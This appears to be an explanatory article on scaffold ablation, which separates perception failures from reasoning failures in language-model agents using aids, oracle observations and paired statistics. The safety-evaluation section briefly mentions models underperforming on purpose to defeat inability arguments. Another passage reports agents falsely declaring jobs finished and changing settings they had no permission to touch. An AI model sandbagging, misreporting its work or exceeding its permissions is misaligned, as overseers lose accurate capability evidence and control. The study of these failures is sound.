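# Scaffold Ablation: Telling Reasoning Failures from Perception Failures in Language Models

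## Why a failed task does not name its cause

Scaffold ablation is a method for finding why an AI system fails at a task. An evaluator runs the same task several times, adds or removes one known kind of help each time, and infers the cause of failure from how the score changes. If a system that kept failing starts to succeed once someone types out what is on the screen, it probably had trouble reading the screen. A score alone gives almost no information about the cause, because a system that misreads its instruments gets the same zero as one that reads them correctly but draws the wrong conclusion.

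### The basic terms

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. This lets it answer questions, write code and draw up plans. A vision-language model also accepts images, so an evaluator can give it a screenshot with a written request. Either kind becomes an agent when other software lets it act. The model outputs a step, such as a command to run, and the software carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the job ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, uses "agent" only for systems that pursue goals in this way with little or no human oversight.

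The harness is the software around the model. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides its work into six jobs: turning raw feedback into observations, choosing which instructions and history to show the model, controlling retries and stopping, translating the model's proposals into real operations, storing memory, and enforcing permissions and budgets. A fault in any of these can look like a fault in the model. For example, if the harness shrinks every screenshot until the small print blurs, the agent will seem unable to read. Zhang and colleagues ran several models in each of four harnesses and found that the ranking of the harnesses changed with the model and the benchmark, so a score reflects the model and harness together.

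A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Evaluators can make its tasks easier in several ways, including hints and reasoning scaffolds. A hint is text that gives the model information about the task it would otherwise have to find or infer, such as that the fault is in the database. A reasoning scaffold organises the model's thinking without stating any fact about the task, for example by telling it to list three possible causes before acting. Writers use the word "scaffold" loosely. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, uses it as another word for the harness, while *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to the tools and memory modules that developers add to a harness. In "scaffold ablation", it covers aids of every kind. Ablation means removing one component while keeping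 the rest unchanged, to see what depended on it.

### Five ways to score zero

Suppose an online shop has stopped taking orders and an agent has an hour to restore it. The shop runs on a database, a queue that holds waiting orders, and a web server. The agent can run commands, and it has a screenshot of the monitoring dashboard and a folder of old logs. A small amber label beside the database in the screenshot warns that its disk is full, and this warning appears nowhere else. No document gives the restart order, but the agent can infer it from the logs of past outages, in which the successful recoveries restarted the database first, then the queue, then the web server. The agent has to free disk space and then restart the three parts in that order.

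It can fail in at least five ways:

- It misreads the screenshot and takes "disk 100% full" for "disk 10% full".
- It could read the label if someone asked, but it attends to a large red graph nearby and the warning never enters its account of the problem.
- It frees the disk space, then wrongly infers from the logs that the queue must start first.
- It works out the right order, but forty commands later it has lost track of what it has already restarted, and it skips the queue.
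- It writes down the right order and then restarts the web server first.

The grader checks whether the shop is taking orders at the end of the hour. All five runs get a zero.

In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 faults to repair in working installations of business software. The best combination of model and settings passed 64.3% of the time. The researchers sorted the 1,948 failures by the condition in which the agent left the software: a planted fault still in place, a forbidden change to some other setting, or a repair that did not survive a restart. These classes are much more informative than a pass rate, but they describe the software's condition rather than the cause of the failure. An agent may leave a fault in place because it never saw the evidence or because it saw the evidence and misjudged it, and both runs go in the same class.

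One way to look for the cause of a failure is to read the record of the run. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) classifies failures from such records, with separate labels for agents whose input lacked essential information and agents that overlooked relevant information in their own history. However, an early error can lead to others, so the visible mistake may come long after its cause. In the shop example, if the record shows that the web server restarted first, the agent may have made a wrong inference, lost its place or disregarded the plan. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) goes further with agents that navigate through buildings and streets. It compares the output of each capability (perception, memory, planning, decision) with the expected output supplied by an expert model. This method requires a separate output for each capability, but many agents produce only a stream of commands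 with some commentary, which may not reflect what drove the commands.

### Running the same task four times

The evaluator can instead intervene, using two aids for the shop task. One is a correct written description of the dashboard, including the disk warning, and the other is a sentence giving the restart order. The agent attempts the task several times with neither aid, with each alone, and with both, because the same agent can pass on one attempt and fail on the next.

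| Supplied to the agent | What the agent must still do | What success here suggests, if the agent fails unaided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Read the dashboard, infer the order, keep track, carry out the plan | (the unaided run) |
| The reading | Infer the order, keep track, carry out the plan | It had misread the warning or not noticed it |
| The order | Read the dashboard, keep track, carry out the plan | It had inferred the wrong order |
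| Both | Keep track, carry out the plan | If neither aid was enough alone, reading and inference were both in the way |

Four runs only begin to separate the possible causes. The written description helps both an agent that misreads something and one that fails to notice it, and researchers call both problems "perception." A weaker hint, telling the agent to look again at the database panel, would help if the agent had overlooked the label but not if it couldn't read it. An agent that fails even with both aids may be losing its place or ignoring its own plan. A running list of completed steps would help in the first case but probably not in the second.

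A model can also fail a task without having done anything wrong. Anthropic advises that when a leading model scores 0% over many attempts, the task is usually broken. It gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which initially scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. With these faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%.

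Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues (2026) came close to the four-run design in *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*. They had three models, all from before the newest generation, steer through small mazes with locked doors and gates. In a preliminary round with 45 runs per condition, the models solved 27 when given a picture of the maze and a written description of its current state, but only 5 when given the picture alone. Adding an explanation of how the keys, switches and gates work to the picture and description made no visible difference, with 25 solved. On these mazes, leaving out the description therefore reduced success far more than leaving out the rules. The experiment lacks the fourth condition, in which the rules are explained but the description is withheld, so it can't show whether the rules would have helped a model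 that had only the picture.

The gap matters for the main result of the same work. In the main evaluation, Guruprasad and colleagues withheld the written description, explained no rules, and used a different set of mazes. The models solved 6 of 150 runs and none of the 105 that contained a switch and a gate. In 38 of those 105, the agent at some point stood on a working switch and needed only to press it. The same models opened 15 doors with keys, which is about as difficult as using a switch. Guruprasad and colleagues conclude that the models failed to discover what switches do. That is a sensible conclusion, but a key has the colour of its door and a switch is a plain circle on a tile, so the models may have failed partly because they did not recognise the switches. The researchers accept that part of the gap may be perceptual and propose rebuilding the mazes in text to find out.

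### What depends on the answer

A developer needs to know the cause of a failure to choose the right fix. If the shop agent misreads screenshots, the easiest fix may be to send it the dashboard's figures as text. If it loses its place, the harness can keep a list of finished steps. If it infers the wrong order from good logs, neither change will help, and the developer may need a better model. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) sorts agent failures by the missing capability so that developers can match each kind of failure to a particular change in the harness.

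The results of Fu and colleagues suggest how guessing the wrong cause can waste money. Across eight models, moving from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest raised the pass rate from 39.2% to 43.8%, a difference small enough to be chance, and multiplied the mean cost of a run by 2.3. More reasoning is a natural fix to try when an agent fails at a complicated repair, but a large share of the failures had other causes. In 1,638 runs the agent carried out every step of the reference repair, and 672 of those runs still failed, about half of them solely because the service had not recovered. Some agents had declared the job finished while a backlog was still draining, and others had removed the fault but left the damage it had already done. The causes also differed between models. Some ran out of time, others changed settings they had no permission to touch, and one lost many runs because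 its provider served it too slowly.

A model can also diagnose a fault correctly and still choose the wrong repair. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 302 recorded incidents in an online shop built from many small services. Models with a retrieval system usually named both the failing service and the type of fault, but in 39.5% to 62.0% of those correctly diagnosed cases they chose an invalid repair, such as restarting a service when the fault lay in the address lookup it depends on. A fixed rule that chose a repair from the correct diagnosis found a valid one only 59.9% of the time, so the service name and fault type leave out some of what is needed to choose a repair. Some of the models may therefore have lacked knowledge that the diagnosis did not test, rather than failing to act on what they knew.

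What a benchmark measures also depends on why models fail it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 61.2% aimed to measure a composite ability, one made up of several others. It recommends measuring the components separately, and testing any incidental skill a task demands, such as producing a strict output format, on its own. A benchmark of a hundred tasks like the shop repair might be called a test of "operational reasoning". If most failures came from not reading labels like the amber one, it would rank models largely by how well they read small print, and a developer who improved that skill could report the higher score as an advance in reasoning.

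Readers then generalize such results further. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited thousands of published evaluations and estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% disclose in the full text whether the mode was on. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a capability claim that does not explain how researchers elicited the capability is a claim about a testing configuration. Similarly, but more specifically, a claim about why a model failed should state which aids the model had and which it lacked.

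Wrong attributions matter most in safety evaluations, where a failure can be used as evidence that a model is safe. A developer may argue that a model is safe to release because it could not carry out some harmful act even if it were motivated to. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) calls this an inability argument and notes that it assumes the model performed to the best of its abilities in the test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it on a given occasion. A failed performance does not imply that the competence is absent. If the agent in the example had orders to sabotage the shop and failed only because it could not read the dashboard, its inability would end once someone connected it to a text feed.

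Harmless behaviour in agents that operate phones may reflect inability rather than good judgement. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) reports that removing the screenshots from 200 test cases raised the share of runs in which the agents did nothing useful from 35.3% to 77.0%, and lowered the share of unsafe actions from 13.0% to 4.1%. The agents appeared about three times safer only because they could no longer see the screen. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. A failure that persists when the evaluator supplies both the reading of the input and the rule to apply is better evidence of inability than a score of zero without help. It still covers only the aids the evaluator tried, and a model that was underperforming on purpose could fail with all of them.

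## What counts as perception and what counts as reasoning

Researchers count both misreading the shop's amber label and overlooking it as failures of perception. Some also use "perception" to include inferring a state of affairs that no single input shows. "Reasoning" is used just as loosely, so claiming that a model fails at one and not the other means little without saying which tasks each word covers.

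### Three senses of perception

Reading the input means turning pixels or characters into a correct record of what is there. If an agent can report the text beside the database when someone points to the spot, it can read that text.

An agent notices something it has read when it includes it in its account of the problem. An agent can read without noticing. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) left a file with the complete solution in the agent's working folder. Agents often printed the file's name and carried on without mentioning it. The characters had reached the model intact, and agents could use the solution when their instructions pointed to it.

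Estimating a hidden state means inferring the actual situation from incomplete or unreliable signs. Suppose the shop's dashboard had no disk label. The agent might still conclude from slow queries, a few failed writes and a two-day-old disk reading that the disk was probably full. It could read every sign correctly and still get the estimate wrong.

*Isolating Perception for Multi-View Planning under Occlusion-Induced Partial Observability* (2026) separates reading each view from reconciling the views. Its tasks use photographs of blocks from several viewpoints, with some blocks hiding others. A vision-language model reports what each view shows, and an ordinary program, the solver, combines the reports into one arrangement. Where depth was ambiguous, the model picked the correct view almost every time, so the obstacle was reconciling the views. In scenes of 100 blocks, models with downloadable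 weights recovered only about 10% of the placements even with the solver, against 98.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the weaker models were failing at reading. An evaluator who called both jobs "perception" would have reported the two failures as the same and missed that a solver fixes only the failure to reconcile views.

### The parts of reasoning

Reasoning starts from a correct account of the situation. The shop agent induces a rule when it infers the restart order from the old logs. It applies the rule when it concludes that the queue comes next because the database is already running. It plans when it schedules the hour so that it frees disk space before restarting anything and leaves time to check that orders are moving.

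These parts can fail separately. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, found that models working from pictures stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right answer. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, divide solving a visual puzzle into perceiving the examples, inducing the rule, perceiving the test case and applying the rule. They attribute each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. This counts each failure only once, but if the model misread an example, the failure is classed as a perception error even when the model would have missed the rule anyway.

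The four steps suit a puzzle with a single answer. Over an hour of commands, an agent can also lose its place, make an execution error such as typing the wrong service name, or act against its own correct diagnosis, which is known as the knowing-doing gap. A two-way split between perception and reasoning usually counts all of these as reasoning failures. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) defines reasoning as drawing conclusions and making decisions from available knowledge. Its list of reasoning failures includes weak working memory, trouble suppressing a habitual response and trouble switching between tasks. Psychologists have good reasons to link these skills to reasoning, but the label is too broad for choosing a fix because it covers both an agent that needs a list of finished steps and one that needs a better model.

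### A rule that exists only in drawings

Some failures are hard to classify as perception or reasoning, even with the terms separated. *Visual Cipher Bench* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 40 puzzles whose rules appear only in the pictures. Each puzzle has one to three black-and-white line drawings and only an instruction to submit an answer. The agent has an hour, may write code to inspect the images, and gets no feedback while working. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight recent models, solved 26.7% of the puzzles. On those that depend on inducing a rule or cipher from examples, all the models and settings together produced 5 correct answers in 870 attempts.

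The researchers then took ten puzzles and gave three of the models a hint stating the core rule. Success rose from 12.2% to 51.1%. On the rule-induction puzzles among the ten, it rose from 0 to 23 of 27 runs. A control hint, which described how to represent the puzzle's state but left out the rule, raised overall success only to 16.7%, so the extra text explains little of the gain. Hong and colleagues conclude that the agents' main weakness is discovering rules from visual evidence.

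That phrase covers two weaknesses: misreading the example drawings, and reading them correctly but failing to find the pattern. Stating the rule overcomes both, because the solver no longer needs the examples. Some evidence points away from plain misreading. Even with the hint, the models had to read the symbols they were decoding, and they did so well enough in 23 of 27 runs. The researchers also reviewed a selection of failed runs and found that agents typically settled on a rule that fitted some of the examples and never checked it against the others. Still, stating the rule also tells the model which features to look at, so models without the hint may have failed because they didn't notice those features.

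The same hint helped much less on the logic puzzles, where successes rose from 1 in 27 runs to 6. Hong and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to execution, but some may be better described as planning failures. In the main evaluation, some agents found the right rule and then tried every combination of unknowns until the hour ran out, although the puzzle's constraints would have eliminated most of those combinations.

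Plain text can raise the same difficulty. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) had OpenAI's o1, an older model, work a mechanical lock through a robot arm. Even when o1 had a correct list of the lock's positions, it sometimes misstated what its last move had changed. Zenkri and Brock call these errors reasoning failures because the list required no perceptual inference. But the model still has to read the list, and to spot a change it has to remember the previous list.

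### Why there may be no sharp line

One argument against a firm border between perception and reasoning is that recognising objects can count as either. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles, the solver works out the rule that turns one small coloured grid into another from example pairs, then applies it to a new grid. Wang and colleagues define perception as recognising the meaningful objects in such a grid and reasoning as inducing patterns among them. But the grid doesn't mark where objects begin, so a solver sees five green cells as a cross only if it already groups cells into shapes. Beger and colleagues, who use puzzles of the same type, include parsing a scene into objects among the basic concepts that abstract reasoning draws on. If a model takes the cross for two separate bars, Wang and colleagues could call this a perception error and Beger and colleagues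 a reasoning error, and the model's behaviour would not show which label is right.

What a model needs to recognise in an image can also depend on how it solves the problem. *Vis2State* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes a description of a visual puzzle, runs a program on that description, and may return to the image or revise the description after getting the result. The model is still identifying what the picture contains while it solves the puzzle.

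The other argument is that whether a puzzle's format makes it perceptually hard depends on who is solving it. People find many ARC puzzles easy as coloured pictures. Wang and colleagues point out, though they did not measure it, that the same puzzles are far harder for people when the grids are written as rows of digits. A person who fails with the digits has read each one correctly and could follow the rule at once in colour. The models that Beger and colleagues tested, by contrast, did much better with digits than with pictures.

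A person and a network shown the same picture may not receive the same input. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, notes that human vision is sharp and coloured only near the centre of gaze, while a network may receive the whole image at uniform resolution. The limits of the human eye account for part of what researchers had taken to be a deep difference in processing, which was that alterations too faint for people to see could change a network's answer. When Elsayed and colleagues passed the images through a model of the human retina first, only visible alterations fooled the networks, and people who glimpsed a cat picture altered in this way tended to call it a dog as well.

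### Defining the split by an intervention

A defender of the distinction can accept all this and define the split by an intervention instead of a boundary inside the model. A failure then counts as perceptual to the extent that correct observations remove it. To test this, the evaluator supplies an oracle observation, which is a correct description of the state, in place of the raw input or beside it. If a model succeeds at rate r with the raw input and at rate c with the oracle observation, the perceptual share of its failures is (c − r) / (1 − r).

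In Guruprasad and colleagues' maze experiment, 40 of 45 runs failed with the picture alone, and 18 failed when the written description was added. The 22 failures that the description eliminated, 55% of the original 40, count as perceptual. Calculating this share doesn't require deciding where perception ends and reasoning begins, and another evaluator can check it by repeating the runs.

The drawback is that the verdict depends on the description the evaluator supplies. Suppose the evaluator tells the shop agent that the dashboard shows a large red graph, a clock, and an amber label reading "disk 100% full". This corrects a misreading but leaves the agent to notice what matters. The shorter description "The database disk is full" also tells the agent what matters. If the agent's only fault is inattention, its failure counts as perceptual under the short description but quite possibly not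 under the long one. Similarly, the list of positions did not stop o1 from misstating its last move, but a line naming the part that had just moved might have. Calling a failure perceptual therefore means that a particular description removed it, so the evaluator has to publish that description with the verdict.

Agents with two faults are also hard to classify. If the shop agent misreads the label and would also infer the wrong restart order, it still fails when the oracle observation is the only help it gets. Its failure then does not count as perceptual, even though it misread the screen. The earliest-error rule that Wang and colleagues use counts the same failure as perceptual.

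Some tasks probably have no neutral description. Anyone describing Hong and colleagues' drawings in words has to choose which features to mention, and mentioning only the relevant ones reveals much of the rule.

Correct observations can fail to help even a model that clearly misreads what it sees. The model Zenkri and Brock tested misjudged the camera images far more often than the list, yet it opened the lock equally often with either and opened it sooner with ordinary colour images. Its perceptual share is therefore zero, or negative if speed counts. This is odd for a system that kept misreading its camera images, but it follows from the definition, under which a misreading counts only when correcting it improves the result.

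### Competence, performance and task demands

The same worry about reading too much into a failure is much older than language models. Firestone traces the distinction between competence and performance to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Native English speakers sometimes say "swimmed" and get lost in sentences with several nested clauses. Nobody concludes that they don't know English, because limits of memory and attention explain the errors. By contrast, a person who speaks only English can't follow Mandarin because they don't know the language.

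Psychologists tell such cases apart by changing the test to remove a possible obstacle, and scaffold ablation relies on the same logic. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When experimenters measured only how long babies looked, they stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests that the babies expected the objects to fall. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Removing the obstacle revealed an ability in the babies and strengthened the case that the chimpanzee's inability was real.

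Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely its behaviour meets that standard. These definitions avoid the argument about whether a model "knows" anything. They object that researchers readily doubt that a high score reflects ability but seldom ask whether a low score conceals ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) similarly questions excusing slips in people while counting them against models.

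When a model fails to show an ability it has, the cause is often an auxiliary task demand, which Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, describe as a feature of a task that makes it harder in ways unrelated to the capacity under test. Removing such a demand makes the test purer, which is different from making it easier. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, whereas turning the same sums into word problems changes its demands. A written description of the dashboard makes the shop task a purer test of inference from logs, but telling the agent the restart order removes the inference altogether. If a developer wants to know whether the agent can read dashboards, the written description invalidates the test.

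Hu and Frank measured the effect of such demands on 13 open models, all long superseded. In one grammar test, they checked whether a model gave a higher probability to "Rachelle had bought that chair" than to the same sentence ending in "chairs". In a more demanding version, they asked the model which sentence was more correct. Models generally scored better when the probabilities were compared directly, but the gap between the two versions was smaller for larger models. The gap also narrowed with size for predicting the last word of a passage and for completing number patterns, but the narrowing was not statistically significant for trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. A demanding test can therefore exaggerate how far a weak model trails a strong one in the ability being tested.

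Hu and Frank admit that their notion of a demand is informal. Millière and Rathkopf call a demand auxiliary for a system if the failure comes from parts of the system other than those that explain its successes. By this criterion, a demand that is trivial for a person may be a serious obstacle for a model. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute over letter puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Webb and colleagues found that language models matched people on these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, saw the scores drop, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models of the time did poorly without running code.

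Millière and Rathkopf also count limits on computation as auxiliary, since a model that fails when it must answer immediately may solve the same problem with a longer chain of thought. They classify interference inside the network the same way, for example when memorised answers override a general method the network has already learned.

A defender could explain away any failure by claiming that the model wasn't tested under "ideal conditions". A critic could equally insist that keeping track of positions is part of solving letter analogies, so a model that can't do it is bad at them. The criterion can settle this dispute only if the evaluator can identify which parts of the model are responsible, so Millière and Rathkopf call looking inside the model the most direct method. An evaluator who sees only behaviour can, like Nim's teachers, remove a suspected obstacle and stop blaming it for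 the failure if the failure remains.

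## Changing the information while the task stays the same

Removing a suspected obstacle is informative only if nothing else changes. If an evaluator gives the shop agent a written description of the dashboard and accidentally gives it an extra twenty minutes too, either could explain a better score. Defining the task formally lets the evaluator specify what an aid may and may not change.

### The task as a decision process

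A standard way to write such a task is as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting step by step without seeing the whole situation. It has five main parts:

- The states are the conditions the world can be in. A state of the shop includes the free disk space, which of the three parts are running and how many orders are waiting.
- The actions are the moves available to the agent, here the commands it can run.
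- The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. It captures what happens if the queue restarts before the database.
- The reward is the score: 1 if the shop is taking orders at the end of the hour, 0 if it isn't.
- The observation function determines what the agent receives in each state, such as a screenshot or the output of a command.

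A starting state and a time limit complete the description. "Partially observable" means the agent receives observations instead of the state. The full disk is part of the state, but the agent receives only a picture with a small amber label. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

The model supplies the policy, which gives the probability of each action given the prompt and everything the agent has seen and done so far. An information ablation should change only the observation function or the prompt. The dashboard description changes the observation function, because the agent receives different text in the same state. The sentence giving the restart order changes the prompt. A running list of finished steps also changes the observation function, if observations may depend on the history as well as the current state. But a new command that restarts everything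 in the right order changes the available actions, and clearing the disk beforehand changes the starting state. Either might raise the score without showing what the agent had failed to read or infer.

Strictly speaking, changing the observation function produces a different process, and often an easier one. "The same task" here means the same world, the same moves and the same standard of success.

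An ablation can change the task even if it leaves the simulator alone. *EnvHarness* (2026) describes a system that customises training environments only by altering what passes between agent and environment, yet its components can still lengthen a task or change its difficulty. The evaluator therefore also has to check each part of the harness. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a harness into system prompt, tool interface, observation, context management (what the model sees of its own history) and workflow. An information ablation can change the prompt, the observations and the displayed history, but should leave the tools and workflow as they were.

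Yi and Song (2026) state in *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* that a comparison isolates one component only if the two harnesses are identical in all the others. This condition is hard to meet in practice. In one of their examples, a harness runs a faulty command and shows the agent the error, while another blocks the command and reports the block. The two harnesses therefore differ both in the text the agent sees and in whether the command ran.

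### The gap and what must stay constant

The gap is the success rate with the aid minus the success rate without it, for the same model on the same tasks. In Guruprasad and colleagues' mazes, the gap for the written description was 49 percentage points. The perceptual share is the gap for an oracle observation divided by the failure rate without the aid.

Crediting the gap to the aid requires holding several things constant besides the model:

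- Starting states: both runs begin from identical copies of the shop, with the same logs and the same backlog.
- Random seeds: a seed fixes chance events in a simulator, such as when the next order arrives. It can't make the model behave identically, because a changed prompt alters the probabilities of its very first words, so each condition also needs several runs.
- Action interface: the agent has the same commands, with the same names and descriptions.
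- Answer format: if one condition asks for a choice from a list, so does the other.
- Grader: the same program or judge scores both conditions, preferably without knowing which is which.
- Time and token budget: the agent gets the same hour and the same allowance of tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write.

The budget is hard to hold constant. A long description uses up tokens, so an agent with a fixed allowance has fewer left for thinking, but a larger allowance is a second aid. An aid can also help by saving time. If the shop agent needs forty minutes of searching to find the full disk and its time limit is shorter, the description lets it succeed even though it could have diagnosed the fault given more time. Rerunning the unaided condition with a longer limit would show whether this is the case.

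In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, with three seeds each. They fixed each model's exact version, serving software and context window, as well as the deadline and the seeds. The harness and its fit with the particular model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. Much of the difference came from runs that produced no answer. The harnesses usually differed more in how often they produced an answer than in accuracy on the questions they answered in common. An evaluator who looked only at the scores could mistake a missing answer for bad medical reasoning.

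Wang, Zhao and Ding built a second harness in which they could turn off one mechanism at a time, but even a single switch can change more than one thing. One switch replaced a full list of tools with a search function, which changed both the text the model saw and how the harness routed its calls. Either change could have caused any effect on the score.

### A safety test that lost its answer options

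The task can change without the evaluator intending it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), released in March and revised in October, tested whether a harness changes how safely a model answers. Six models, since superseded, each received 2,617 test items in four set-ups, giving 62,808 responses. The items covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether the model refused the right requests. All but the refusal items were multiple choice.

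In the first set-up, the model answered directly. In the second, it could reason in steps and use simple tools. In the third, the same model, acting as a critic, reviewed its draft. In the fourth, called map-reduce, one call to the model broke the item into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls answered them, and a final call combined the results and chose an option.

Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the tool set-up. Gringras traced the workers' inputs and found the answer options in only 8 of 423. The workers were answering open questions, and only the final call received the original item. On the truthfulness items, a worker had to recall a fact that a model answering directly could pick from a list. The larger drop therefore may not mean that dividing a question among several calls weakens a model's safety training.

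Gringras then appended the options to every worker's prompt and reran a sample of the bias and truthfulness items on five of the models. This recovered 40% to 91% of the loss in four models and none of it in the fifth, Llama 4. In the March version, the range was 40% to 89%, and GPT-5.2 scored 82.2% when answering directly, 67.7% under map-reduce and 73.5% with the options restored, so it regained 5.8 of the 14.5 points it had lost. In the same version, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 89.0% to 75.0% and recovered to 87.5%.

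The March version attributed the recovered part of the loss to format and the rest to disrupted reasoning. The October version drops this split, with good reason. The repaired prompts listed the options but also told the workers to consider them, so they added an instruction along with the missing information. Seeing the options may also help a worker reason by clarifying the question. The unrecovered part may not be a reasoning failure, because each worker still saw only its own sub-question. The rerun does show that in four models much of the loss depended on text the harness had dropped, so the 7.3 points are poor evidence that map-reduce damages safety training.

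Answer format can change which model looks safest. On the sycophancy items, GPT-5.2 scored highest with multiple choice, and Claude Opus 4.6 with open answers.

The same study had trouble keeping the model constant. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced 2,000 of the responses collected for Gemini 3 Pro. Separately, 66 of GPT-5.2's responses were stored with the prompt for a different item. Gringras excluded all of these, along with empty responses and a few that could not be scored, which left 60,112 for analysis.

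### Adding an aid or removing one

An evaluator can add an aid to the bare task or remove one from a version that includes every aid. These two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same aid.

The shop agent in the earlier example both misreads the label and would infer the wrong restart order. Adding the correct reading to the bare task doesn't improve success, which makes the reading look useless, but removing it from the fully aided task lowers success from 100% to zero, which makes it look essential.

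Overlapping aids produce the reverse. If the evaluator supplies both the dashboard description and a hint that the database disk is full, either one is enough for an agent whose only fault is misreading the label to succeed. Adding either aid alone raises the score by 100 points, but removing one when both are present doesn't lower it, because the other is still there.

*SRAG* (2026) reports a result of this second kind from a system that adds several types of metadata to documents to make them easier to search. Using all the metadata together produced large gains on most kinds of query, but removing any single type made no statistically significant difference. The paper suggests that the types overlap and compensate for one another, and that noise hides small effects. It warns against concluding that the individual types are unimportant.

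Removal is also harder to interpret when the agent was trained to use what is removed. *Harness-1* (2026) describes a search agent trained inside a harness that tracks its progress. The researchers switched off one tracking mechanism at a time, without retraining, and examined the queries that the agent could no longer solve. On those queries, the agent spent a larger share of its actions on searching, while reading documents and verifying claims fell by a factor of two to six. These failures show how the agent copes without a mechanism it was trained to use, but an agent trained without that mechanism might have developed better habits.

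Removing a mechanism also shows nothing if the mechanism was never active. Wang, Zhao and Ding point out that a scaffold summarises old history only under particular conditions, so switching this off may change nothing on short tasks.

Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that removing a component measures its contribution when the others are present. Guruprasad and colleagues tested the maze rules this way, giving the models the written description both times. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), which scores the earlier steps of an agent's run by their influence on a later action, treats adding and removing as complementary measures. A developer who can make only one fix needs to know what each aid does when added to the bare task, while someone deciding which aids to drop from an existing harness needs to know what happens when each is removed. For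 two aids, the four runs described for the shop task provide both measurements.

### Items fixed and items broken

Because both conditions use the same tasks, the evaluator can compare the results task by task. The model passes some tasks in both conditions and fails others in both. The aid fixes a task if the model fails it without the aid but passes it with the aid, and breaks a task if the reverse happens. The gap is the number of tasks fixed minus the number broken, divided by the total number of tasks.

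Suppose an aid fixes 15 tasks out of 100 and breaks 5, a gain of 10 points. With f tasks fixed, b broken and n in total, the standard error of the gain, which measures how far chance would typically move it, is

√(f + b − (f − b)²/n) / n

The standard error here is √(20 − 1)/100, or about 4.4 points. The 95% interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.5 to 18.5 points.

Suppose the evaluator kept only the totals, 50 passes without the aid and 60 with it. The usual formula for two unrelated groups gives a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100), which is 7 percentage points. The interval runs from −3.7 to 23.7 and includes zero, so the same data no longer show that the aid helped. Matching the precision of the paired analysis would take about 2.6 times as many tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the paired calculation where practical.

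McNemar's test uses the same counts to check whether chance alone could explain the gain. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the test in terms of fixes and breaks. The test ignores tasks with the same result in both conditions and treats each remaining task as a coin toss between fixed and broken. The example has 20 tosses, and a fair coin gives a split of 15 to 5 or more uneven, in either direction, about 4% of the time.

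The same 10-point gain could also come from an aid that fixes 40 of 100 tasks and breaks 30. The paired interval is then about −6 to 26, which is wider than the unpaired one because pairing narrows the interval only when the same tasks tend to pass in both conditions. This aid also changes the result on 70 tasks, so its effect is very different from that of an aid that fixes 10 and breaks none.

A task may break by chance rather than because the aid did harm. If an agent has an even chance of solving each of 20 borderline tasks, running it twice with no change will produce, on average, five "fixed" tasks and five "broken" ones. Repeating the unaided condition shows how much of this chance variation to expect.

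Repeated runs of one task are not independent evidence, however. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) matched runs by model, task and repetition to compare a prewritten plan with a placebo, shuffled text of the same word count. The plan raised success by 7.2 points over 265 matched pairs. They calculated the 90% interval by resampling whole tasks, and it was still wide, from 1.2 to 13.4 points, because 24 tasks provide limited evidence about tasks in general.

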